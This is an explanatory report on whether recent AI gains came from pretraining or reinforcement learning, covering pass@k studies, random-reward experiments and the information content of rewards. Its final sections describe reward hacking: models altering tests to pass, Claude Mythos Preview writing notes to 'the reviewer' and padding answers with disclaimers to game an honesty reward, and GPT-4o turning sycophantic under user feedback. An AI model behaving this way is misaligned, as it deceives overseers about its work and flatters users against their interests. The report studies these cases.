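Ord corrected for this in October 2025. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at several lengths of reasoning against the logarithm of the number of tokens, and found that they lay close to a straight line. He then extended the line back to the number of tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used, *n*₀:

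$$\text{RL boost} = s_{3.7}(n_0) - s_{3.5}(n_0), \qquad \text{length boost} = s_{3.7}(n_1) - s_{3.7}(n_0)$$

where *s* is a model's score and *n*₁ is the number of tokens in the longest reasoning tested.

| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Length boost (points) | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

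The correction matters because extra tokens raise scores so much. On the Mock AIME, a set of practice problems in the style of the competition, Ord's line rises about 30 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, two to three times as many tokens would add 9 to 14 points, more than the whole RL boost he finds there.

The choice of units may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Ord counts percentage points, while Ho and Berg convert scores into compute, and near the top or bottom of an S-shaped curve a few points can represent a lot of compute. Ord accepts that a straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, but says that even with an S-shaped curve, the RL boost is still much the smaller of the two. Both calculations also assume that the two Claude models share a base model. If Anthropic had improved the base model as well, some of the gain credited to RL would have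 come from pretraining, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion.

Neither calculation includes the older model reasoning at length. The Mock AIME gains, measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ordinary score, make the gap visible:

| | Short answers | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0 | not measured |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | +4 | +49 |

Ord adds the training first, which accounts for 4 points, and then the length, which accounts for 45. Adding the length first could give a very different answer. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained 10 points from writing as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, length would account for 10 points and training for the other 39. If the older model would have gained nothing, training would account for all 49.

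The missing number probably isn't zero, because a developer can have any model answer a question many times and take the most common answer. It is also unlikely to be close to 49, because models of GPT-4's generation could already write out their reasoning and hadn't achieved results like o1's by doing so.

Ord's split is the right one for working out costs. He estimates that the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models, but that their longer chains of thought could make each answer 30 times as expensive. To judge what would have happened without RL, it is more useful to compare the two models when both reason at length. Unless Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have made good use of the extra tokens by itself, most of the 49 points depended on RL.

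A model can also learn to reason at length by imitation. DeepSeek's smaller models did, but they imitated text from a model that DeepSeek trained with RL. RL has also had benefits beyond longer answers. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* reports OpenAI staff as saying that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, and by Ord's measurements o3 needs only about a third as many tokens to match o1's performance.

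### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026, developers were improving pretraining and RL at the same time, which made their effects much harder to separate. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks as well as public ones. The scores of its earlier models lay close to a straight line, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line.

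*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) gives two of Anthropic's estimates of how much growth sped up. If the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changes at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate depends heavily on two models released two months apart, so moving either release by a few weeks would have changed it a lot.

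The size of the jump is easier to establish. The article's estimate, read by eye from Anthropic's graph, is that Mythos Preview is about 8 points above Opus 4.6, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The title's "over eight months" comes from multiplying the two months between the releases by 4.28. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the old trend. That trend was then rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it.

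The size of the jump on a public scale is disputed. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, got a less impressive result when he converted the scores to the public ECI with help from Claude. According to the article, his graph appears to contain an error, but Anthropic may also optimise its models for its own internal benchmarks.

Some evidence suggests that pretraining played a large part. According to a leak, Mythos Preview belongs to Capybara, a new tier of models larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects that scaling up or improving pretraining drove much of the gain. He guesses that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the company's overall supply of compute. But that amount is roughly in line with the long-run trend in training compute. On its own, it would explain a jump above the trend in capability only if Anthropic's earlier models had used less compute than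 the compute trend implies.

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and puts it about 1 point above the old trend, within the normal variation. If an improved RL method had caused Mythos Preview's jump, Anthropic could have used it on Opus 4.7 too, and that model should also have risen clearly above the trend. This is weak evidence that a larger base model caused the jump, because the RL method may not have been ready in time for Opus 4.7, or it may work better on a larger model.

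Anthropic says that the gains it can identify came from human research, not AI assistance, but it keeps the details secret. That research could have improved pretraining, RL or both. Only Anthropic could try to separate the two contributions. It would need to apply the older RL recipe to the new base model and the new recipe to an older base model, then compare the results with the two original pairings. Even then, there might be no single correct split, because a better base model can make the same RL more effective, just as RL made long reasoning more effective in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

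Mythos Preview also looks less exceptional beside models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate of progress, but he argues that this explanation fails once the internal models are included. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research, which could speed up work on pretraining as much as work on RL.

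### A verdict by date

Before 2024, AI progress came mostly from pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* says that, until recently, developers trained most language models with about 100 times as much pretraining compute as post-training compute. RLHF made the models much more pleasant to use but accounted for a small part of what they could do.

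The older pattern lasted into 2024. That June, before o1 came out, Anthropic reported that its mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed Claude 3.0 Opus, its previous top model, on a number of benchmarks. From o1 until late 2025, most of OpenAI's improvement, at least in mathematics and programming, came from RL and the long reasoning it made worthwhile, while the base models barely changed.

That conclusion doesn't apply to every laboratory. Kourabi and Patel estimate that the post-training of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading reasoning model of 2025, used less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining. Pretraining could therefore account for much of the model's improvement over earlier ones, though the small share of compute doesn't prove that post-training contributed little, since o1 also came from a small amount of RL.

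The evidence doesn't show that either pretraining or RL produced most of the progress in 2026. Cotra and Denain find that since February the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen by about 0.156 nats a year, seven times as fast as before. Pretraining therefore probably contributed more than it did in 2025, but OpenAI then trained these base models extensively with RL. Capability measures also became less precise at about the same time. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, so the size of the combined gain from pretraining and RL is also uncertain.

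## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring out existing ones?

RL greatly raised R1-Zero's score on AIME problems, but the higher score doesn't show whether the model learned to solve new problems or became more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If RL only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and better pretraining raises that limit. If RL can create abilities, a developer could keep improving an old base model with RL.

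### What pass@k measures

Researchers look for the limit by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256), because 0.99²⁵⁶ is about 0.08. If RL raises its success rate on a single attempt (its pass@1) from 1% to 50%, its pass@256 only rises from 92% to almost 100%. Measured by pass@256, the model could already solve the problem before RL, and RL made it do so more often.

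A benchmark score is an average over problems, so pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 1% of the time. After RL, it might solve one of them 60% of the time and the other never. Average pass@1 then rises from 1% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to versions of the same models trained by RLVR. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led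 by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Programming tasks and mathematics problems with pictures gave similar results.

In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from a mathematics collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

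They also checked which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that the base model couldn't, but failed on four that the base model could solve.

With so many attempts, some successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used on this benchmark. They removed the problems that looked guessable and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for five of six problems, excluding one ambiguous case. Guessing also can't explain the programming results,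 since a random program almost never passes a full set of unit tests.

There is less evidence for their further claim that the RL-trained model's lines of reasoning already exist in the base model. They measured the probability the base model assigned to the RL-trained model's answers, which were among the answers the base model was most likely to write. But they tested only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model per problem.

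Distillation did raise the limit. A Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. R1 is much larger and had itself been trained with RL, so this result doesn't show whether the new patterns came from R1's pretraining or its RL.

Even if the limit is real, these models were still well below it. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B solved fewer than 30% of the test problems in one attempt, while the base model could solve 69% within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and all left a gap of more than 40 points between these two scores. Better RL could therefore have improved this model a great deal without better pretraining.

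### Rewards that carry no information

If a model already has an ability, even a useless reward might bring it out. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by changing only what earned a reward during training. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
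|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which attempts were right, so most of this improvement must have come from something the model already had. Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, though it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have added only about 8 points, so the habit explains at most part of the 21-point gain.

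The February 2026 revision of the paper traces the effect to GRPO's clipping. Suppose clipping lets a single batch raise a token's probability by at most 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 is not restricted, because its limit of 1.08 is higher than any probability can be. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel on average, but clipping removes some of the upward pushes on rare tokens. The model therefore drifts towards what it already tended to write, which happened to be useful for this Qwen model.

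Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers. Shao and colleagues conclude that researchers should test RL methods on several model families, since large gains on Qwen may not reflect an improvement in ability.

The model's training data may also have included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Results on AIME 2025, which postdates these models' training data, fit this explanation. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on it, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

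Researchers still disagree about why random rewards improve Qwen's results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) accepts that the MATH data may be contaminated, but argues that its own training problems are clean because they don't appear among the sources Alibaba lists for the model. *Checking the Checkers* notes that random rewards have also helped some models outside the Qwen family, and that the clipping effect may be too small to matter. If contamination is the main explanation, RL with random rewards was helping Qwen recall answers, and the gains are little evidence of whether RL can teach a model to reason.

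*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards to measure how much ability training can draw from a model without telling it what is correct. In one experiment, the training prompts were strings of random tokens. The results depended heavily on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens, so the prompt can bring out useful behaviour that random updates then reinforce.

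### Getting the gain by sampling

Some of the gain from RL is available without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) kept the base model's parameters fixed and changed only how they sampled answers. They sampled each answer in proportion to *p*⁴, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer, so an answer twice as probable as another comes up 16 times as often.

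Lowering the temperature is a simpler way to favour probable text. This setting exaggerates the differences between token probabilities at each step, which isn't the same as favouring probable whole answers. Suppose there is one possible answer beginning with A, with a probability of 0.40, and two beginning with B, each with a probability of 0.25. A low temperature favours B as the first token, because the two B answers have a combined probability of 0.50. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers favours A, because 0.16 is more than the B answers' combined 0.125. In reasoning, squaring whole-answer probabilities helps the model avoid a first step that looks promising but has no good continuation.

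Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after it, and compares the old and new versions by the model's own probabilities, without ever checking whether the answer is right. It always accepts a rewrite that scores better in this comparison and sometimes accepts one that scores worse. After ten of these steps, it extends the text by another block.

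| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Karan and Du's sampling | RL (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (code) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval (code) | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

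Sampling nearly matched RL on mathematics, the subject of the RL training, and beat it on code. It also kept its advantage when the models were given many attempts, while the RL-trained model's pass@k flattened. Sampling's large lead on code with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, is partly due to RL on mathematics having made that model worse at programming.

The low-temperature column shows how much the size of an RL gain depends on the baseline. On MATH-500, lowering the temperature raised the Qwen model's score by 19 points, compared with 29 from RL. The lower temperature brought it to 69.0%, close to the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues reached by training the same model on coin tosses. The match could be partly coincidence, because the model is sensitive to prompts and settings, and the two groups may have used different ones. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize the baselines in several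 RL papers, arguing that RL should at least beat the score a base model gets when its prompt includes a few worked examples.

Karan and Du's method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers averaging 679 tokens. This multiple grows in proportion to the length of the answer, so with the same settings, a chain of thought of 20,000 tokens would need about 260 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The experiments therefore show that sampling can replace a modest amount of RL on short answers, but not whether it could produce the long reasoning of a model like o3.

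### Problems the base model never solves

Researchers at Nvidia disputed the limit soon after Yue and colleagues proposed it. In *ProRL* (2025), they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They periodically reset the reference copy that keeps the model from drifting too far. The trained model outperformed the starting model over a wide range of *k*, and solved some tasks that the starting model failed regardless of how many attempts it had. The gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest. But the starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so ProRL shows what long RL can add to a distilled model, not to one that has only been pretrained.

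A run of failures also can't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row. So some of the problems that a model seems to gain or lose the ability to solve during RL will have been solvable throughout.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this difficulty by inventing skills that no pretraining corpus could contain. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of text, for example by reordering its characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They taught Llama 3.1 8B what each function does, then hid the definitions and trained the model with RL on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), rewarding only the correct final string. They tested it on combinations of functions that had not appeared in the RL stage.

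After RL on combinations of at most two functions, the model's accuracy on unseen combinations of three rose from about 5% to 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. RL on single functions produced almost no improvement on combinations of more than two. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same pairs did little better, with accuracy on combinations of three never exceeding 2.6%. The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, provided the model had first learned the puzzle's basic operations.

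Yuan and colleagues think averages over mixed benchmarks hide this kind of learning. RL mostly reorders the base model's answers on problems the model can already solve, and these problems dominate the average. But RL substantially raised pass@k on the hard combinations, where the base model's pass@k was near zero.

Other groups have found similar results on related tasks. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused 24 of the string functions and again found that RL substantially improved accuracy on unseen combinations. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, sorted solutions to Countdown by the shape of the calculation. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers and with shapes absent from training. They remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes, where most of the calculation falls on one side.

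The results differ when a task needs something other than a new combination of skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL greatly improved models on individual mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that needed a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models in *OMEGA* did little combining of skills because their training never rewarded it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found little transfer from basic skills to harder tasks that needed operations absent from training.

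Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, disagree more directly. In their experiments with models of up to 32 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning taught the models to combine functions, and RL maintained the skill without extending it to deeper combinations. Success depended on having a few examples that the model couldn't solve by a shortcut. Yuan and colleagues' fine-tuning may have failed because its examples lacked this property, but the two groups used different tasks, so the conflict is unresolved.

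### Can sharpening create an ability?

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that makes the two answers easier to reconcile. A long solution succeeds only if every step is correct, so small improvements at each step multiply. If a task takes 40 steps and the model's success on each is independent, its chance of completing the task is the product of its chances of getting each step right.

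| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 40 steps | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.00000013% | about 750 million |
| 90% | 1.5% | about 68 |
| 98% | 45% | about 2 |

At every step, RL has only made the model more reliable at something it could already do, but success at the whole task has gone from something nobody would ever see to something routine. A nonzero chance of success isn't enough to show that the 60% model already had the ability to do the whole task, because a program that types random letters also has a nonzero chance of proving any theorem with a short enough proof.

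A success rate high enough for researchers to detect may still be too low to be useful in practice. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average to produce a right answer, which then has to be recognised among the wrong ones. A program can do this for code with good tests or proofs in a formal language. But picking out the one good business plan in 100 may be nearly as hard as writing it, so a model that gets it right half the time is much more useful than one that rarely does.

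### When RL extends a model's reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained a model from scratch to find out when RL adds more than reliability (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*). They pretrained the 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic stories, such as counting the animals in a zoo, with each problem needing 2 to 10 operations. They then applied RL with problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, to rule out lucky guesses.

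Zhang and colleagues found that on problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as in Yue and colleagues' results. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by as much as 42 points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. They conclude that RL extends ability only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the RL problems are hard for the model but not out of reach. This could explain why studies find no new ability in school mathematics, which is common on the web, but do find it in invented tasks.

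The base model also needed some exposure to a new setting before RL could extend its skills there. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of simple problems set in a different kind of story. When these problems made up none or 0.1% of the data, RL could not extend the model's skills to that setting. At 1%, it could, even on problems of 20 operations. For the same compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

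*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that RL can do badly when a model starts with little ability at a task. On chains of four string functions, direct RL stayed below 3% accuracy after up to 80 million tokens of training. A model that first learned from worked examples of such chains began RL at about 40% and reached about 50% with half as many tokens.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that Yue and colleagues' falling curves can hide new abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 8 rollouts per problem. A model that succeeds once in 8 attempts will almost certainly succeed within 256, so more practice on that problem can't raise its pass@256. But more practice can make the model's answers more alike, causing it to lose solutions to other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training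 set, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Through the same training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all 8 rollouts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the model learns nothing when every rollout fails. Giving each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the average lets the model learn what to avoid. The decline that Yue and colleagues measured therefore seems to come at least partly from how developers usually run RL.

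Preventing a model from losing existing abilities is easier than adding new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a method that protects the model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only rarely. Most of the method's advantage over standard RLVR comes from preserving this ability. According to the paper, going beyond what the base model can do still requires something more, such as distillation, search, tools or a graded series of problems.

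### Do the results hold for larger models and longer training?

Most of these experiments are tiny compared with the training runs at the companies whose progress they are supposed to explain. Yue and colleagues' 450 steps produced about 460,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's 5.3 million. The run also went through its 2,000 training problems nearly 29 times, and Chen and colleagues blame this kind of repetition for the loss of variety. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would eventually enable a model to surpass its base model, and suggested that agents working over many turns might learn more than models answering single questions.

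Evidence from work on larger models in 2026 is mixed. *LUMOS* (2026) found that RLVR's advantage over supervised fine-tuning narrowed substantially as models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and suggests that RL builds reasoning ability in small models but mainly reduces the number of attempts larger ones need. This is only indirect evidence about whether RL creates new abilities, since supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model something new.

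*Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems into chains, with the answer to one used as an input to the next. On chains of three problems, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% accuracy after RL on pairs, compared with 58.5% after RL on single problems. The gain was larger for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 40.3% to 69.4%. Training on pairs therefore improved performance on chains longer than those in training. But these figures are average accuracies over eight attempts, so they don't show that the models were unable to solve the problems before.

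Base models have also changed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a paper on the development of a new base model, uses pass@k with many attempts to judge base models on hard problems. It reports that recent base models from Alibaba and Nvidia, with 35 and 120 billion parameters, can solve difficult tasks without examples in the prompt, even if only rarely. It finds pass@k especially informative after a model's "reasoning stage". If that stage includes text from RL-trained models, a base model's pass@k partly reflects earlier RL.

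The open mathematics problems that OpenAI's recent models solved would make a better test than AIME, because there were no existing solutions for a model to memorise. OpenAI could give the base model with a loss of 0.76 many thousands of attempts at the same problems and check them with a proof checker. If the base model found the proofs often enough for repeated sampling to be practical, RL would mainly have saved computation. If it never found them, RL could have either created a new ability or brought out one too rare to appear in the samples, and the developer would need RL in both cases.

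## Why is reward such a limited teacher?

RL can improve a model only where developers can supply a useful reward. In the simplest case, that reward is a single pass or fail at the end of an attempt thousands of tokens long, and it carries at most one bit of information.

### How much information is in a pass or fail?

In information theory, an event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so rarer events carry more. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, a pass carries −log₂ *p* bits and a fail carries −log₂(1 − *p*). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average:

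$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A single pass-or-fail result can convey at most 1 bit of information on average, when the model passes half the time. This limit falls towards zero when the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, because the result is then easy to predict.

Suppose a model passes a hard problem 1% of the time and each rollout is 10,000 tokens long. A pass carries 6.64 bits of information and a fail 0.0145, so a rollout carries about 0.08 bits on average. Pretraining text carries roughly 2 bits per token, so 10,000 tokens carry about 20,000 bits, or about 250,000 times as much. With GRPO and 16 rollouts per question, there is an 85% chance that all 16 fail and the model learns nothing from 160,000 tokens.

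Ord makes this comparison for real systems in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimates that pretraining provides at most 16 bits of information per token at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem and a later version used about 23,000, so he estimates that RL on long reasoning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that each attempt needs a million output tokens. He concludes that the shift to RL reduces the information available per unit of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

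Ord points out that these figures are upper bounds. The one for pretraining is especially likely to be an overestimate, because some of the surprise in text is due to chance. If the lowest achievable loss on OpenAI's code were 0.6 nats per token, a base model with a loss of 0.76 would have only 0.16 nats (0.23 bits) per token left to learn. Ten thousand tokens would then offer about 2,300 bits instead of 20,000, which is still far more than 0.08 bits.

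Dwarkesh Patel has extended the argument to models that rarely succeed. He considers a task whose answer is a single token, and compares learning from a pass or fail with learning from the right answer, as a model does in pretraining.

| Model's success rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
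| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Above a success rate of 50%, a pass or fail carries more information than the correct answer does. But Patel argues from scaling laws that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same compute. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 then takes as much compute as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and most of the compute is spent at success rates so low that RL provides almost no information. Another method, usually pretraining, has to raise the success rate first.

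### Why so few bits can be enough

RL works much better than we would expect from these numbers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's success rate on AIME problems more than quadrupled, even though its 5.3 million rollouts gave it at most 5.3 million bits (about two-thirds of a megabyte) of information on whether its answers were correct.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that RL can work with so little information because a pass or fail concerns exactly the result the developer wants. On this account, pretraining provides far more information, but most of it is noise for any one task. A model can spend many bits learning to predict the exact wording of a hasty forum comment (Ord's example) without getting any better at proofs.

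The essay's main evidence is a comparison between RL and fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts. Fine-tuning uses the ordinary next-token loss, which gives a signal at every token. The essay reports that fine-tuning does worse than RL, although it should easily do better if the density of the signal were all that mattered. Yuan and colleagues found the same with their string functions.

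This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model wrote the rollouts itself and the only new information in them is that they passed. Fine-tuning on them uses the same scarce rewards as RL and discards the failures, which RL also learns from. The explanation may still be right, but testing it would require a comparison with fine-tuning on text the model didn't write.

Rewards are also noisy. According to the essay, many rollouts fail for silly reasons, such as one badly formed request to a tool. Rewarding a successful rollout also reinforces any mistakes in it, as Andrej Karpathy complained in an October 2025 interview with Patel. Developers need many rollouts to average out this noise.

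The essay and the critics agree that RL can only make changes that take few bits to specify. It can turn a model that occasionally completes a task into one that usually does, but it couldn't teach a model English from nothing. That is why the programs Irpan described in 2018 needed so much practice, and why developers now use mid-training to prepare a model for RL. The shortage of information therefore limits how far RL can move a model from its base more than how quickly the model improves once it is close to succeeding.

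### Making the signal denser

Partial credit can provide more information from each attempt. A program scored by how many of ten unit tests it passes has eleven possible scores, which can carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. A finer score, such as a 32-bit number, could carry 32 bits in principle, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones.

Process rewards score the steps of a solution as well as its result. When adding up the multiples of 3 between 1 and 100, a model might correctly find the first and last multiples, then count 34 of them instead of 33. A pass/fail reward would penalise the whole attempt, while a process reward could credit the correct start and penalise only the miscount. But somebody or something has to judge each step. If people do it, the labelling costs return, and if another model does it, its mistakes become part of the reward. DeepSeek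 found it hard to make proxy rewards of this kind work for R1.

A value function is a second network that estimates, partway through an attempt, how likely the model is to succeed. Suppose the estimate is 25% at the start, stays at 25% through a digression, and rises to 80% when the model counts 33 multiples. The training algorithm can then credit the count with the 55-point increase and give the digression nothing. The value function learns from the same passes and fails as the model, so it adds no outside information. It pools the results of many attempts to work out which steps tend to matter. Value functions were standard in older RL, but according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, they do worse than simple methods like GRPO on language models.

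Distillation gives the densest signal. A teacher model can supply its full set of probabilities for every token, so the student learns how likely each alternative was as well as which token was chosen. Pretraining on text gives less information per token because it shows only the word that someone wrote. But distillation needs a teacher that can already do the task. This makes it an efficient way to copy an ability from one model to another, but it can't help a developer improve its best model.

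### What can a program check?

A program can check a task if a correct result is easy to recognise, as in mathematics, code and some browsing tasks. For example, it can check a website's final state to see whether the model ordered the right item. It can't check in this way whether an essay is insightful or a business plan is sound. Developers often handle such tasks with a rubric, a list of criteria that another model uses to grade the answer. This extends RL to more subjects but replaces an exact check with a judgement.

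Even exact checks have loopholes. The tests for a program cover only some of the inputs it might receive, and a model with access to the test files might be able to change them. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the developer intended. It doesn't require a special tendency to cheat, because RL updates depend only on the score. Suppose a model completes a task honestly in 1% of its attempts and passes by altering the tests in 5%. Five out of every six rewarded attempts then involve cheating, so RL strengthens cheating more than honest work. If a broken environment makes the task impossible to complete honestly, only cheating gets a reward.

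Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some less obvious examples. During the RL training of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic noticed the model adding notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and restarted from an earlier version of the model.

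Rewards based on people's reactions have the same weakness. OpenAI came to rely more on one-click feedback from ChatGPT users, and Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that this helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. The change was a great success by OpenAI's internal measure of daily active users. The feedback was plentiful and cost almost nothing to collect, but it measured whether users liked an answer, not whether the answer was good for them.

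### Tasks a model can repeat

Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from an identical starting point. Coding tasks are ideal because a thousand agents can each work on their own copy of the same repository.

His example of a task that isn't like this is computer use, where a model operates websites and applications as a person would. Success is easy to check, yet progress has been much slower than in coding or mathematics. Patel says this is because a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout without Amazon detecting and blocking them. He accepts that there are other reasons. For example, pretraining data contains little good visual material of this kind, and video quickly fills the context window, the amount of material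 a model can take in at once.

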